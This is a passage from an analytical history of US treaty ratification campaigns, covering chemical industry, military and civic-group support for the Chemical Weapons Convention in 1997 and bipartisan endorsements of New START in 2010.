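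Companies and diplomats met in Canberra in September 1989, and trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to help governments achieve a ban. The industry then set up a forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who chaired the CMA's chemical weapons group, said it had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required.

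### Trial inspections and trade secrets

Webber said the association had begun with many of the same worries that opponents were raising in 1997, and that its top priority had been protecting confidential information. Practice inspections at working plants let companies find out how serious the risk to that information was.

The first American trial at a commercial plant took place in February 1989 at Akzo's site in West Virginia. The plant made a chemical that has ordinary uses but can also be turned into a nerve agent. In March 1990 a team went to the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which produced thiodiglycol, and rehearsed the whole sequence from declaration to routine inspection. That September the government simulated a challenge inspection at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana, where the company and the inspectors negotiated over access.

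These exercises helped negotiators write rules that companies could accept. Managers may cover sensitive equipment. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government and the international inspectorate normally sign an agreement, with the owner closely involved, on which areas inspectors may enter and where they may take samples. If a process depends on a secret catalyst, managers can give inspectors the raw material and the finished product but not the mixture in between.

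Some tests, however, suggested that inspections could expose trade secrets. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who opposed the treaty, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about exercises at two industrial chemical plants. At one, analysts could detect a chemical at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, they could identify the product and some details of how the plant made it from soil and water collected outside the buildings. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspections might add only marginally to the risk of industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods. That was probably true for the industry as a whole, but a company that depended on one secret process still had reason to worry.

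### Equal rules and lost sales

American companies already worked under what the CMA's board called the world's strongest controls on exports of weapons ingredients. The treaty would require other countries to control their own exporters, which would reduce any advantage foreign competitors had. Webber said the treaty "simply forces other nations to do what we are already doing".

The industry even asked for more inspections, because it wanted equal treatment. Plants that made the recognised dual-use chemicals were mostly in Western countries, so a treaty that covered only those plants would have burdened mainly Western companies. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed a system of random inspections covering every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Each plant would have a low chance of a visit, and competitors elsewhere would share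 the burden. The negotiators widened the treaty's coverage considerably, though not as far as the industry wanted. The American government liked the idea at first but drew back when it realised that inspectors would gain routine access to sensitive military sites.

By 1997 the treaty's trade restrictions gave companies a more urgent reason to support it. The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States had joined. From that date, member countries would need certificates of peaceful use to sell Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals to any country outside the treaty, and three years later they would have to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to those countries. American negotiators under Presidents Reagan and Bush had insisted on these restrictions to put pressure on countries that refused to join, but the restrictions would apply to American companies if the Senate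 rejected the treaty.

The CMA estimated that the treaty's trade restrictions could put $600 million a year in sales at risk. The estimate appears without a calculation in a February 1997 White House fact sheet, which the Federation of American Scientists republished as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. A letter from Webber, quoted in the Federation's *Business backs the CWC*, refers more loosely to "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". The losses would most likely have come from Schedule 2 chemicals, the only group with much commercial trade that members would have to cut off completely. The full $600 million was only 1 per cent of the industry's exports of about $60 billion a year, but it would have mattered a great deal to the few companies that made those sales.

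### Costs and benefits for one plant

A rough calculation shows how the treaty could pay for itself at one plant and not at another. The example is a hypothetical plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical and exports some of it. Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented mid-sized family firms and opposed the treaty, accepted that filling in a form might take only two and a half hours, but said that gathering the information might take hundreds. The company in the first trial inspection reported spending 100 hours and $10,000, or $100 an hour. At that rate, a declaration that took 300 hours would cost $30,000.

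The cost of an inspection is harder to estimate. The $10,000 from that first trial is probably too low, because industry representatives warned that real inspections with foreign inspectors would work differently. Kearns mentioned up to $500,000, but that matches a Defense Department estimate for large, complex sites with highly secret work. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected it was too high even for those sites. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, suggested up to $50,000, based on his experience of environmental inspections. The table uses his figure.

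If the $600 million in threatened sales were spread evenly over the roughly 140 sites that handled scheduled chemicals, each site would lose about $4.3 million in sales a year. If a site earned 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it would lose about $430,000 in profit a year.

Dixie, the second case, made no scheduled chemicals, but it made enough other organic chemicals to have to declare them. With at most 20 inspections a year among roughly 1,900 sites, its chance of being inspected in any year was about 1 in 95.

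| Yearly amount | Imaginary Schedule 2 plant | Dixie Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | $30,000 | $250 |
| Inspection | $50,000 | About $530 on average |
| Profit at risk if the United States stays out | $430,000 | None from the trade restrictions |

The Schedule 2 plant gains more than five times what it spends. It would still have a net gain if an inspection cost $300,000, the top of the range another company, Sterling Chemicals, gave the committee, but two such inspections in a year would eliminate that gain. Dividing the sales evenly probably understates the benefit. If all the losses fell on the 35 or so Schedule 2 sites, each would lose about $17 million in sales. A lower profit margin would reduce the benefit.

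Dixie's expected costs were trivial, but it would get nothing in return. Johnson told senators that the paperwork was not unduly burdensome and that he worried more about what an inspector might learn than about the cost of an inspection.

### Large companies and small ones

Opponents of the treaty argued that the CMA spoke for big business. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, said large companies got along well with governments everywhere and had the staff to deal with bureaucracies. He argued that regulation could even help them by keeping smaller competitors out of the market. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher and former presidential candidate, repeated the argument a week later and said the treaty was in effect a new tax on innovative companies.

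The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty's reporting rules to weigh more heavily on small companies, especially the 230 or so that made chemicals to order. Most of these had fewer than 100 employees, and those that handled scheduled chemicals would have to keep amending their forecasts because they often could not predict their orders. By contrast, one large manufacturer already had about 1,700 of its 50,000 employees working mostly on reports to regulators, so the new rules would add little to its work.

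Johnson explained why trade secrets also divided the industry. Large companies mostly make basic chemicals such as ethylene in bulk, using methods anyone can license or look up, and they compete on scale and location. Dixie made small batches of specialised chemicals using methods it had developed itself. An inspector who watched one of its reactors could note the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and Dixie would lose its advantage over competitors. Biden called this a legitimate worry. Reinsch replied that Dixie would face no inspections for at least three years, and that his department would then help it agree on which rooms and procedures to keep out of sight. Those measures would protect Dixie better against an honest inspector than against a spy, who, Bailey pointed out, could wipe up a sample with a handkerchief.

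Other companies seem to have misunderstood the treaty. Wayne Spears, who employed 1,100 people making plastic pipe fittings, told senators that he would not go ahead with an expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain. His company would probably have had nothing to declare because it made plastics, though it could in principle have faced a challenge inspection. An executive at Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, estimated that reporting would cost up to $500,000 a year for its three refineries, mainly because they used chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia. The administration said that refineries were exempt and that companies that only used such chemicals did not have to report them.

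Webber answered that a third of the CMA's nearly 200 members had annual sales below $100 million. He said that only about 200 facilities would have to both report and accept inspections, and that CMA members owned most of them. Another association, of more than 260 mostly small makers of specialised chemicals, also supported the treaty. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, said that the treaty would not affect its members. Kearns thought this proved nothing because many of those members ran luncheonettes and insurance agencies.

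Many small manufacturers had probably formed no opinion. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty in early 1993, only 110 took part. Even some companies in the CMA had mixed feelings. The president of Sterling Chemicals wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee with many misgivings about costs and trade secrets, while another Sterling executive signed the CMA board's letter urging the Senate to approve the treaty.

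Critics also suspected the industry wanted to sell more to dangerous countries. One article of the treaty encourages trade in chemicals among members, and Forbes predicted that some American companies would use it as a pretext for doing business with Iran and Cuba. Webber said such suggestions outraged him and that no one had done more than his industry to make American export controls effective. The CMA maintained that the treaty did not override those controls, and Reinsch confirmed that the government could keep its restrictions on Iran and Libya even if those countries joined the treaty.

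Their replies answered the charge about Iran, but the critics had reason to think that companies hoped for freer trade. Four years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had written that the treaty might lead the United States to relax export controls on some member countries, though it expected this to take several years. It said the prospect would give the industry "a strong incentive to support the treaty". Freer trade was only a possibility, however, while the treaty set a fixed date, three years away, for banning sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to non-member countries.

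## What did retired officers, veterans and civic groups add in 1997?

Retired officers could speak with authority on whether the Chemical Weapons Convention would make American soldiers safer. The chemical industry lacked that authority, though it could tell senators what the treaty would cost its companies. In September 1996 the only widely known list of former officials who had taken a position on the treaty was a list of opponents. By April 1997 supporters had their own list of retired commanders, and three retired officers had changed sides. Veterans' organisations and civic groups supported the commanders. These groups had less influence with individual Republicans, but they kept the treaty in the newspapers and helped convince a hesitant White House that it was worth fighting for.

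### The lists of 1996 and 1997

Caspar Weinberger delivered his list of more than fifty names on 9 September 1996, at a meeting to which Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, had invited every senator. According to Krepon and colleagues, White House officials had indicated that the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would come to speak for the treaty, but none of them did.

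Some of the people who signed Weinberger's letter were unknown to most senators, but others were formidable, including Dick Cheney, another former defence secretary; Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations; and General Merrill McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff. They argued that the treaty was neither global nor verifiable and would create a huge bureaucracy. Two days later Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, advised senators in his own letter to beware of "illusory" arms control and attached a list of the treaty's opponents.

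Supporters could answer only with endorsements from the leaders of arms control groups, which impressed few Republicans. The treaty had defenders in the press, including the Los Angeles Times, which published *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* on the day of Dole's letter. But when the Senate dropped the vote on 12 September, Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained of a "barrage of criticism" in the preceding weeks (Congressional Record, *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1996).

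Business Executives for National Security, an organisation of business leaders with an interest in defence, set out to recruit better-known supporters. Its new president, Thomas McInerney, was a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had served in the 1991 Gulf War and had unusually good access to other retired officers. He and a colleague, Erik Pages, approached former commanders with help from Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center. The organisation also had ties to the treaty's industrial supporters, having worked with the Chemical Manufacturers Association to publish a pamphlet in favour of the treaty.

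On 4 April 1997 President Clinton announced that seventeen retired commanders supported the treaty. Colin Powell, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs during the Gulf War, headed the list, which also included other former chairmen and former service chiefs. Two of the seventeen, McPeak and Admiral Wesley McDonald, had signed Weinberger's letter seven months earlier. Jesse Helms answered with a list of opponents. Four days later he opened his committee's hearings with three former defence secretaries who opposed the treaty: Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger.

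Supporters still had the shorter list, but a senator worried about soldiers had good reason to give more weight to people who had commanded them. McPeak and McDonald were especially useful because opponents could no longer cite them. Krepon and colleagues don't say why either man changed his mind. By April the White House and Republican negotiators had agreed on many of the conditions the Senate would attach, which may have satisfied the two men. They may also not have thought very hard about the treaty when they signed the first letter, since people can sign a group letter without studying the subject.

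McInerney and Stanley Weiss also offered Republicans an argument that had little to do with poison gas, in an article for The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. Stevens had it printed in the Congressional Record (1997). They said Helms was right to demand changes at the State Department, which had 19 assistant secretaries while the much larger Defense Department had nine. They proposed that Clinton accept a reorganisation and the Senate approve the treaty in return. The article cannot have brought about the deal, because it appeared on 23 April, six days after Clinton had agreed to the reorganisation and denied any link to the treaty. But it let Republicans present a vote for the treaty as part of a good trade.

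### What the commanders argued

In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of the American stock of chemical weapons, and the Army began the work in 1991. The commanders argued that since the United States was giving up these weapons anyway, the treaty would take nothing more from its forces and would oblige other countries to give up theirs. American troops would then be less likely to face poison gas in a future war.

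The retired officers agreed with General John Shalikashvili, the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that other weapons would deter an enemy from using gas if the United States could not reply in kind. American policy was to respond to a gas attack with "overwhelming and devastating" force. Cheney first stated that policy as defence secretary during the Gulf War, although he later signed Weinberger's letter.

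Powell endorsed this shared argument. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition's forces in the Gulf War, made it more bluntly. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he told the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee on 29 January that he strongly supported the treaty. He said the United States did not need chemical weapons to fight future wars, and that staying out would align it with Libya and North Korea, adding that he would "just as soon not be associated with those thugs".

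Schwarzkopf was a weaker advocate when senators asked about the treaty's terms. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who opposed it, asked whether it would restrict the use of tear gas in rescue operations. Schwarzkopf did not think so, but admitted he had not read every detail. Inhofe then asked whether it would be wise to share advanced protective equipment with countries like Iran, which he believed Article X of the treaty allowed. "Absolutely not," Schwarzkopf said. Inhofe had the exchange printed in the Congressional Record on 8 April.

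Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, had already answered the question about Iran in a letter to another senator. He explained that Article X let each member country choose how to help others protect themselves against chemical weapons. It could pay into a common fund, agree to supply particular items on request, or declare what kind of help it might give in an emergency. The help could be medical antidotes, and none of the options required the United States to share its best equipment. Retired generals were good witnesses on whether the Army needed nerve gas, but senators needed someone like Miller to explain the treaty's terms.

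Opponents also claimed to be protecting soldiers and civilians from attack. Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative group, said the treaty would increase the danger of a chemical attack because it would disarm the United States while hostile countries stayed out. Senator Jon Kyl, a leading opponent of the treaty, undercut that argument in a statement in the Congressional Record (1997). He acknowledged that American law required the country to destroy its chemical stockpile with or without the treaty, and said opponents supported this.

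Kyl's better argument was that the treaty would create a false sense of security and lead the country to neglect its defences against gas. He also quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate that the agencies' ability to monitor compliance was "severely limited". The commanders' experience gave them no particular authority to dispute that estimate, but their claim that the treaty would reduce the amount of gas in the world could be true even if inspectors missed some of it. The administration addressed Kyl's fear of neglected defences by accepting a condition that required stronger chemical defences.

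### Veterans and serving soldiers

On 10 March, when few Republicans had publicly committed themselves, the Vermont Republican James Jeffords made a statement for the treaty under the heading "Veterans Say 'Ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention'". Citing veterans gave him some political cover, because anyone who called him weak on defence would have to explain why they agreed with him.

The Gulf War gave veterans' organisations an obvious reason to take an interest in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Stevens reminded the Senate on 23 April that many Americans who served in the war had been exposed to some type of chemical weapon in Iraq. In *Remarks on the Chemical Weapons Convention and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997), from the same day, Clinton thanked veterans' groups who had come to the White House along with retired officers such as Admiral Elmo Zumwalt.

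It is harder to say how many veterans cared about the treaty. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, wrote in the Washington Times that the "overwhelming majority of our veterans" supported it, but he cited no survey. In her essay for Krepon and colleagues, Amy Smithson mentions veterans' groups only in passing, as one of several kinds of supporter. John Parachini's essay lists who collected endorsements from scientists, lawyers, environmentalists and religious bodies, but the list omits veterans' organisations. Veterans' groups seem to have lent their names and presence but run little of the campaign.

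Stevens had arranged the meeting at which Weinberger presented his list, but now he spoke for the treaty. He named Powell, Schwarzkopf, former Secretary of State James Baker and three former CIA directors among its supporters, and said he could name more. But he told his colleagues that the men and women in uniform should influence the Senate, rather than former and present officials. He believed a poll would show that service members feared chemical and biological warfare more than any other threat.

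He had no such poll and didn't need one to make up his mind, having spent a month in Geneva during the Reagan administration following the early negotiations. He still thought the famous names were worth reading out, perhaps because he was opposing Republicans he normally agreed with, which he said he found difficult.

### How Edward Rowny reached Bob Dole

The third retired officer to change sides was Edward Rowny, an Army lieutenant general who had negotiated with the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear weapons. He had signed Weinberger's letter in 1996, but on 9 April 1997 he testified for the treaty. Senator Joseph Biden later told the Senate that Rowny had run into Dole in the Watergate Hotel coffee shop and pressed him to hear the case again. Dole agreed, and Robert Bell of the White House staff briefed him.

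The result became public on 23 April, the first day of the Senate debate. In the second hour, John McCain interrupted his colleagues to say that Dole was about to reverse his position. At noon Dole appeared at the White House and said he would vote for the treaty if he were still in the Senate.

Dole said the 28 conditions agreed by then had dealt with his main concerns. In September he had demanded a treaty that covered every country with chemical weapons and that inspectors could effectively verify. The conditions met neither demand, because they did not change the treaty's text and could not make Iraq or North Korea join. Smithson calls his reversal transparent for that reason. Dole's political circumstances, however, had changed. In September, approval would have given Clinton a victory weeks before the presidential election. By April, Dole had lost that election and had no further use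 for the issue. Rowny may still have been important, because he had just reversed his own position and gave Dole an occasion to reconsider.

Dole's announcement was an elite cue, a signal from a known leader or expert that people use to form an opinion on a subject they know little about. Many senators, though expected to know more than voters, were waiting for such a signal on this treaty. Several Republicans had told Clinton that they wanted to see how their leader, Trent Lott, would vote. At a party lunch on the 23rd, senators asked the leadership for its position and got no answer. Dole, who had led the Senate Republicans until the year before, announced his position that afternoon.

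Lott waited until the next day to declare his support. He credited a letter in which Clinton promised to be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries abused the articles on trade and defensive assistance. Smithson thinks Dole's announcement may have helped persuade undecided senators, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### The Poison Gas Task Force

Civic groups could not offer senators anyone like Powell. Their main coalition was the Poison Gas Task Force, which limited itself to public education. Parachini chaired it with help from one research associate. It met every two weeks from January, then weekly in April.

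Much of the task force's work consisted of answering Frank Gaffney, whose Center for Security Policy, a conservative research institute, had sent the Senate 26 faxes against the treaty. The task force sent 18. After the 1996 defeat, several senators' offices had told Parachini that Gaffney's faxes left the impression that only opponents felt strongly. Parachini admits that people can reasonably doubt the value of competing faxes, but he thinks the task force at least cancelled out the other side's advantage. John Hilley, Clinton's chief liaison with Congress, reused one of the task force's faxes, a summary of Schwarzkopf's remarks, which he handed out in the Senate's halls.

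Groups with registered lobbyists did the work that the task force could not. The Council for a Livable World, the grassroots group 20/20 Vision and other arms control groups distributed 27,000 postcards to brief activists and prompt them to write to their senators. Activists then came to Washington for a day of briefings and two days of visits to Senate offices. John Pollack, an organiser at 20/20 Vision, looked for community leaders in the states of undecided senators and persuaded them to contact those senators. Congressional staff paid more attention to a personal letter from someone prominent than to a pile of form letters.

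These groups tried to keep the campaign from looking like a cause of the left. EarthAction's *Chemical Weapons Convention (U.S. Alert)* (1997), written for ordinary activists, began its case for the treaty by saying that President Bush had negotiated and signed it. Some protest was unavoidable, however. On 18 March, more than a hundred people in gas masks rallied on the Capitol steps, hours after the task force held a sober press briefing on the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. Ten journalists attended the briefing, which received only modest coverage.

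The civic groups also prevented a split among themselves. Some environmental organisations had threatened to oppose the treaty because they objected to the government's plan to incinerate its chemical weapons. Paul Walker of the environmental group Global Green persuaded some of them, along with other environmental organisations, to sign a statement supporting the treaty. Opposition from environmentalists would probably have lost the treaty few Republican votes, but it would have undermined the claim that only a small group of conservatives opposed it.

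A letter from lawyers may have had a more direct effect. Opponents argued that international inspections of private property would violate the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Barry Kellman, a law professor, and Abram Chayes of Harvard worked with the task force on a reply signed by prominent lawyers and scholars. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee told Parachini that the letter had dissuaded Helms from holding more hearings on the subject. The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April, so supporters had little time for more hearings.

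According to Parachini, the groups also helped persuade Clinton's advisers. In early March some of the president's political staff still doubted that an obscure treaty was worth his time, but Parachini says they changed their minds as editorials, endorsements and polling results accumulated. At least seven White House bulletins on the treaty drew on the groups' material. Parachini had reason to think well of his own coalition, but the bulletins support his claim that the administration found its work useful.

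### Editorials and messages

A series of hostile columns and editorials had appeared just before the planned vote in September 1996. To prevent a repeat, the National Security News Service, a small organisation, sent information to editorial writers in 1997. In the end, ten times as many editorials supported ratification as opposed it. Executive branch officials told Parachini that the editorials were among the outside groups' most valuable contributions.

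An editorial gives the opinion of a few journalists, and newspapers published many of these editorials after receiving a packet of information and a telephone call. The editorials were still useful to senators, who regularly seek the same newspapers' endorsements at election time. Parachini thinks the editorials also reassured the White House that the press would praise Clinton for using his political influence to support the treaty.

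The 30,000 or so messages from Working Assets customers were probably less persuasive. They averaged about 600 per state, but they came from people who had chosen a telephone company partly for its politics, and a conservative Republican could safely guess that few of them had voted for him. Supporters also needed to get speakers on radio talk shows, many of which had conservative hosts, and the Mainstream Media Project booked arms control experts on at least 72 programmes in the final weeks.

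One online magazine invited its readers to vote on the treaty. Opponents led at first, but the task force urged its member organisations to get their supporters to vote, and the final result was 72 per cent to 28 in favour. Parachini found this surprisingly close to the Senate's eventual vote of 74 to 26. The similarity was surely a coincidence, since the campaign had recruited many of the poll's voters.

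### Two polls with opposite results

Both sides also commissioned or promoted proper opinion polls, and each claimed that the public was overwhelmingly with it.

| | Mellman–Wirthlin | Luntz |
|---|---|---|
| People questioned | 1,000 adults | 900 Americans |
| Published | February 1997 | April 1997 |
| Promoted by | Poison Gas Task Force and Senator Richard Lugar | Center for Security Policy |
| What it was about, according to its promoters | An international treaty banning the production, possession and use of chemical weapons | A "flawed" Chemical Weapons Convention |
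| Result its promoters announced | 84% for, 13% against, 3% don't know | "Overwhelming public opposition" |

The difference almost certainly comes from what the pollsters told people before asking for an answer. Chance cannot explain it, because a well-drawn sample of 900 or 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the true figure. Opinion might have moved between February and April, but hardly from one overwhelming majority to the opposite one on a subject most people were not following.

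Krepon and colleagues do not print either poll's questions, but the promoters described the treaty in opposite ways. The task force's summary presents the treaty as its supporters saw it and mentions no cost or loophole. The Center for Security Policy's headline includes the Center's main criticism, and people who hear that a treaty is flawed will naturally be less keen on it. Both results could therefore be accurate, since the public could favour banning chemical weapons but oppose a treaty that fails to do so. Polls could not settle which description fitted the convention, which was what the Senate was arguing about.

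To make its survey look fair, the task force hired the Mellman Group, which worked for Democrats, and had it collaborate with Wirthlin Worldwide, which had worked for President Reagan. That made it easier for Lugar, a Republican, to present the results to seventeen journalists and seven television cameras. But Parachini, an advocate of the treaty, had drafted the questions with the Mellman Group.

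Smithson dismisses the other pollster, Luntz, by pointing out that his firm had predicted a landslide for Dole in 1996. That is a fair criticism of the firm, but a wrong election forecast is weak evidence of how it asked about a treaty. A better reason to distrust both polls is that only 3 per cent of respondents in the first one told Mellman and Wirthlin that they didn't know. When Gallup asked about the test ban in August 1963, 21 per cent had no opinion, even though that treaty was in the news every day. Most people in 1997 were probably reacting to the description they had just heard.

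The 84 per cent figure was still politically useful. In the same survey, 75 per cent said they would vote for a candidate who backed the treaty, and even conservative Republicans preferred such a candidate by two to one. A senior official told Parachini that Helms dropped some of his demands because of the poll, though Helms never confirmed it. McCain said publicly that Lott did not want his party "labeled as the group that's in favor of chemical weapons". An election opponent could make that accusation in one sentence, and voters would know little more about the treaty than the people who answered the poll. The survey was therefore a poor guide to informed opinion, but it gave senators a fairly good idea of how much a vote against the treaty might hurt them in an election.

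## How did former officials of both parties campaign for New START?

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed on 8 April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads each and let them inspect each other's missiles. Even if every Democrat in the Senate voted for it, Obama needed about ten Republican votes, and by December nearly all Republican Senate leaders opposed it.

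Supporters of the treaty tried to win those votes by enlisting retired Republicans. Between April and December they gathered endorsements from former cabinet secretaries, national security advisers, nuclear commanders and an ex-president. The endorsers' most urgent argument concerned inspections, because American inspectors had lost their right to visit Russian missile bases when an earlier treaty, START I, expired on 5 December 2009.

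Republican senators had four main objections. They feared that the treaty would restrict missile defence and that its inspections were too weak. They thought the plants and laboratories that maintain American warheads were deteriorating. They also complained that the treaty did not cover tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, of which Russia was believed to have about ten times as many as the United States.

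### Schlesinger goes first

James Schlesinger testified for the treaty on 29 April, two weeks before Obama sent it to the Senate. He had been defence secretary under Presidents Nixon and Ford and was a close ally of Jon Kyl, whose support the White House most wanted. He had opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and helped Kyl defeat the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The Council for Livable World's *Big Day for New START agreement* (2010), a post by a group that had campaigned for all three treaties, described his testimony as dramatically improving the treaty's chances.

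Schlesinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was "obligatory" for the United States to ratify, mainly because refusing would weaken American influence over other countries that might want nuclear weapons. He admitted that the treaty allowed less verification than START I, but he thought the verification was still adequate and saw no serious limit on missile defence. When Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, asked about tactical weapons, Schlesinger and William Perry, a Democratic former defence secretary, answered that the Senate had to approve New START before the United States and Russia could deal with them.

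Schlesinger's support was at first less firm than treaty supporters later made it sound. According to notes by the Council's John Isaacs, who warned that they might not be exact, Schlesinger's written statement called the permitted number of warheads adequate, "though barely so". When he spoke, Schlesinger replaced those words with "at the reduced level".

Four more Republican veterans of the White House and State Department followed in May and June. James Baker said he was no expert on the treaty's details but that it seemed to take the country in a good direction. Henry Kissinger called it a modest step forward. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Ford and the elder Bush, warned that rejection would throw nuclear negotiations into chaos. Stephen Hadley, who had held the same job under the younger Bush, wanted the committee to deal with senators' questions and then approve the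 treaty.

Senator James Inhofe complained that the Senate had heard 17 witnesses and not one opponent. The Ploughshares Fund's *A Strong Majority for New START* answered that critics could hardly find an expert "beyond the fringe". Inhofe's complaint was still fair, because friendly witnesses can't show how many experts disagree. The Fund's count of former officials was more informative. Of the 24 living former secretaries of state, secretaries of defence and national security advisers, 13 had backed the treaty, none had opposed it, and 11 had not taken a public position.

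### Thirty names in Politico

On 24 June thirty former officials published a joint statement as an advertisement in Politico, a Washington political newspaper. The signatories included the former secretaries of state Colin Powell, George Shultz and Madeleine Albright, and seven former Republican senators. Partnership for a Secure America, a group founded by the Republican Warren Rudman and the Democrat Lee Hamilton, organised the statement. The Ploughshares Fund, which gives money to groups working to reduce nuclear dangers, paid for the organising and the advertisement, as it reported in *Senators Highlight Bipartisan Support for New START*.

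The signers traced the treaty back to a proposal President Reagan made in 1982, which made it harder to dismiss as Obama's pet project. They said it provided essential inspections and would help win Russian cooperation over Iran and North Korea. They also denied that it would constrain missile defence or prevent the United States from maintaining a reliable arsenal. They declared their support but did not ask readers to contact a senator, which may have helped the organisers stay within the limits on lobbying by charities.

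Later that morning Robert Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, held up the advertisement while chairing a hearing on the treaty, where the Defense Department officials who ran inspections in Russia testified. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, read all of it aloud and had it entered in the record. Lugar later told the Senate that only five members of the committee had attended the hearing, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

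### The commanders' letter

Seven retired generals and admirals who had commanded the country's nuclear forces wrote to the leaders of the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees on 14 July. According to Global Zero's *U.S. Military and National Security Leaders Support New START* (2020), they had advised presidents from Reagan to George W. Bush on nuclear strategy. They said the remaining American force would still deter an attack. Their most specific argument was that inspections would let Americans confirm how many warheads a particular Russian missile carried. In an extract printed in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Military Leaders and Bipartisan National Security Officials Overwhelmingly Support New START* (2010), they wrote that satellites and other remote methods could not do that.

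Under START I, the two sides had counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads assigned to its type. Under New START, Russia would declare its actual deployments and give every missile and heavy bomber its own identifying code. American inspectors could then choose a missile and count its warheads.

Mark Kirk, a newly elected Illinois Republican, objected that the treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year. At that rate, he said, it would take more than 40 years to inspect all 800 Russian launchers. But inspectors don't need to see every missile to discourage cheating. For example, if Russia secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten and inspectors checked ten missiles at random in a year, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. This calculation assumes that Russia could not hide the extra warheads before an inspection, though Kirk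 pointed out that it would have at least 24 hours' notice.

The commanders could not settle every dispute about verification. Kirk noted that the United States would lose its permanent monitors at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk. It would also receive flight data from only five Russian missile tests a year, and he expected Russia to choose tests of old missiles. Kirk and the commanders both made accurate comparisons, but he was comparing New START with START I, which had already expired, and they were comparing it with having no treaty.

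### The groups that circulated the names

Each endorsement was news for a day or so, and arms control groups compiled them to keep them in circulation. On 19 July the Arms Control Association published *Why New START is Essential to U.S. National Security* (2010), a collection of quotations with the date and occasion of each. The same day a new group, the Consensus for American Security, announced its support for the treaty. Its members included Shultz, the chief START I negotiator Richard Burt, and several retired generals and admirals. This gave the campaign a standing group of military supporters, though they were senior officers rather than the broad veterans' membership that groups had brought to the White House in 1997.

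By September, the supporters' message had shifted to urgency. On 28 September another group of former officials, including Shultz and Albright, pointed out that Americans had been unable to inspect Russian nuclear forces for 297 days and asked the Senate to act before the end of 2010. Scowcroft and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator from Utah, had urged speed earlier that month in the Washington Times, a conservative newspaper.

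The lists of supporters were longest when the Senate took up the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Widespread Bipartisan Support from the National Security Establishment and U.S. allies* (2010) appeared on 15 December, the day the Senate voted to begin debate. It included allied officials as well as Americans. Lene Espersen, the Danish foreign minister, had said that nobody could accuse her of being soft on security because she also led Denmark's Conservative Party, which she called a sister party of the Republicans.

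### The Republican case

The best-known endorsement came on 2 December, after large Republican gains in the November elections. Five former Republican secretaries of state, Kissinger, Shultz, Baker, Powell and Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote "The Republican Case for Ratifying New START" for the Washington Post. Lamar Alexander had the whole article printed in the Congressional Record when he announced that he would vote yes (*New START Treaty*, 2010).

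The five gave three reasons for Republicans to support the treaty. First, it would restore inspections, without which American knowledge of Russia's arsenal was getting worse every day. Second, it would not limit missile defence. It forbade both sides to convert existing missile launchers for defensive use, but military leaders did not want to do this because new launchers were cheaper and worked better. Third, the administration had agreed to spend much more on nuclear weapons plants, and the five gave Kyl much of the credit. Republicans could therefore present a vote for the treaty as a vote for something their own party had won.

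By then many Republicans also objected to the timing. The Senate was in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of its new members, and Kyl had said there was too little time. The five secretaries expressly declined to recommend when the Senate should vote, so they gave no help to senators who liked the treaty but thought the Democrats were rushing it. They may have had no agreed view, or thought that siding with Obama on timing would lose them Republican readers.

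Other endorsements followed within days. On 7 December, Condoleezza Rice became the sixth living Republican former secretary of state to back the treaty, writing in the Wall Street Journal, though with caveats about missile defence. The next day, the elder President Bush urged the Senate to approve it.

### The opponents' case

Mitt Romney, a former governor of Massachusetts who was preparing to run for president, had called the treaty Obama's worst foreign policy mistake in a Washington Post article that July. He argued that it would give Russia leverage over American missile defences and would not limit Russia's tactical nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, also attacked the treaty, and its new lobbying arm, Heritage Action, could lobby for votes more freely than a charity. Krepon of the Stimson Center complained that Kyl and Heritage had turned a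 modest, uncontroversial treaty into a major public controversy.

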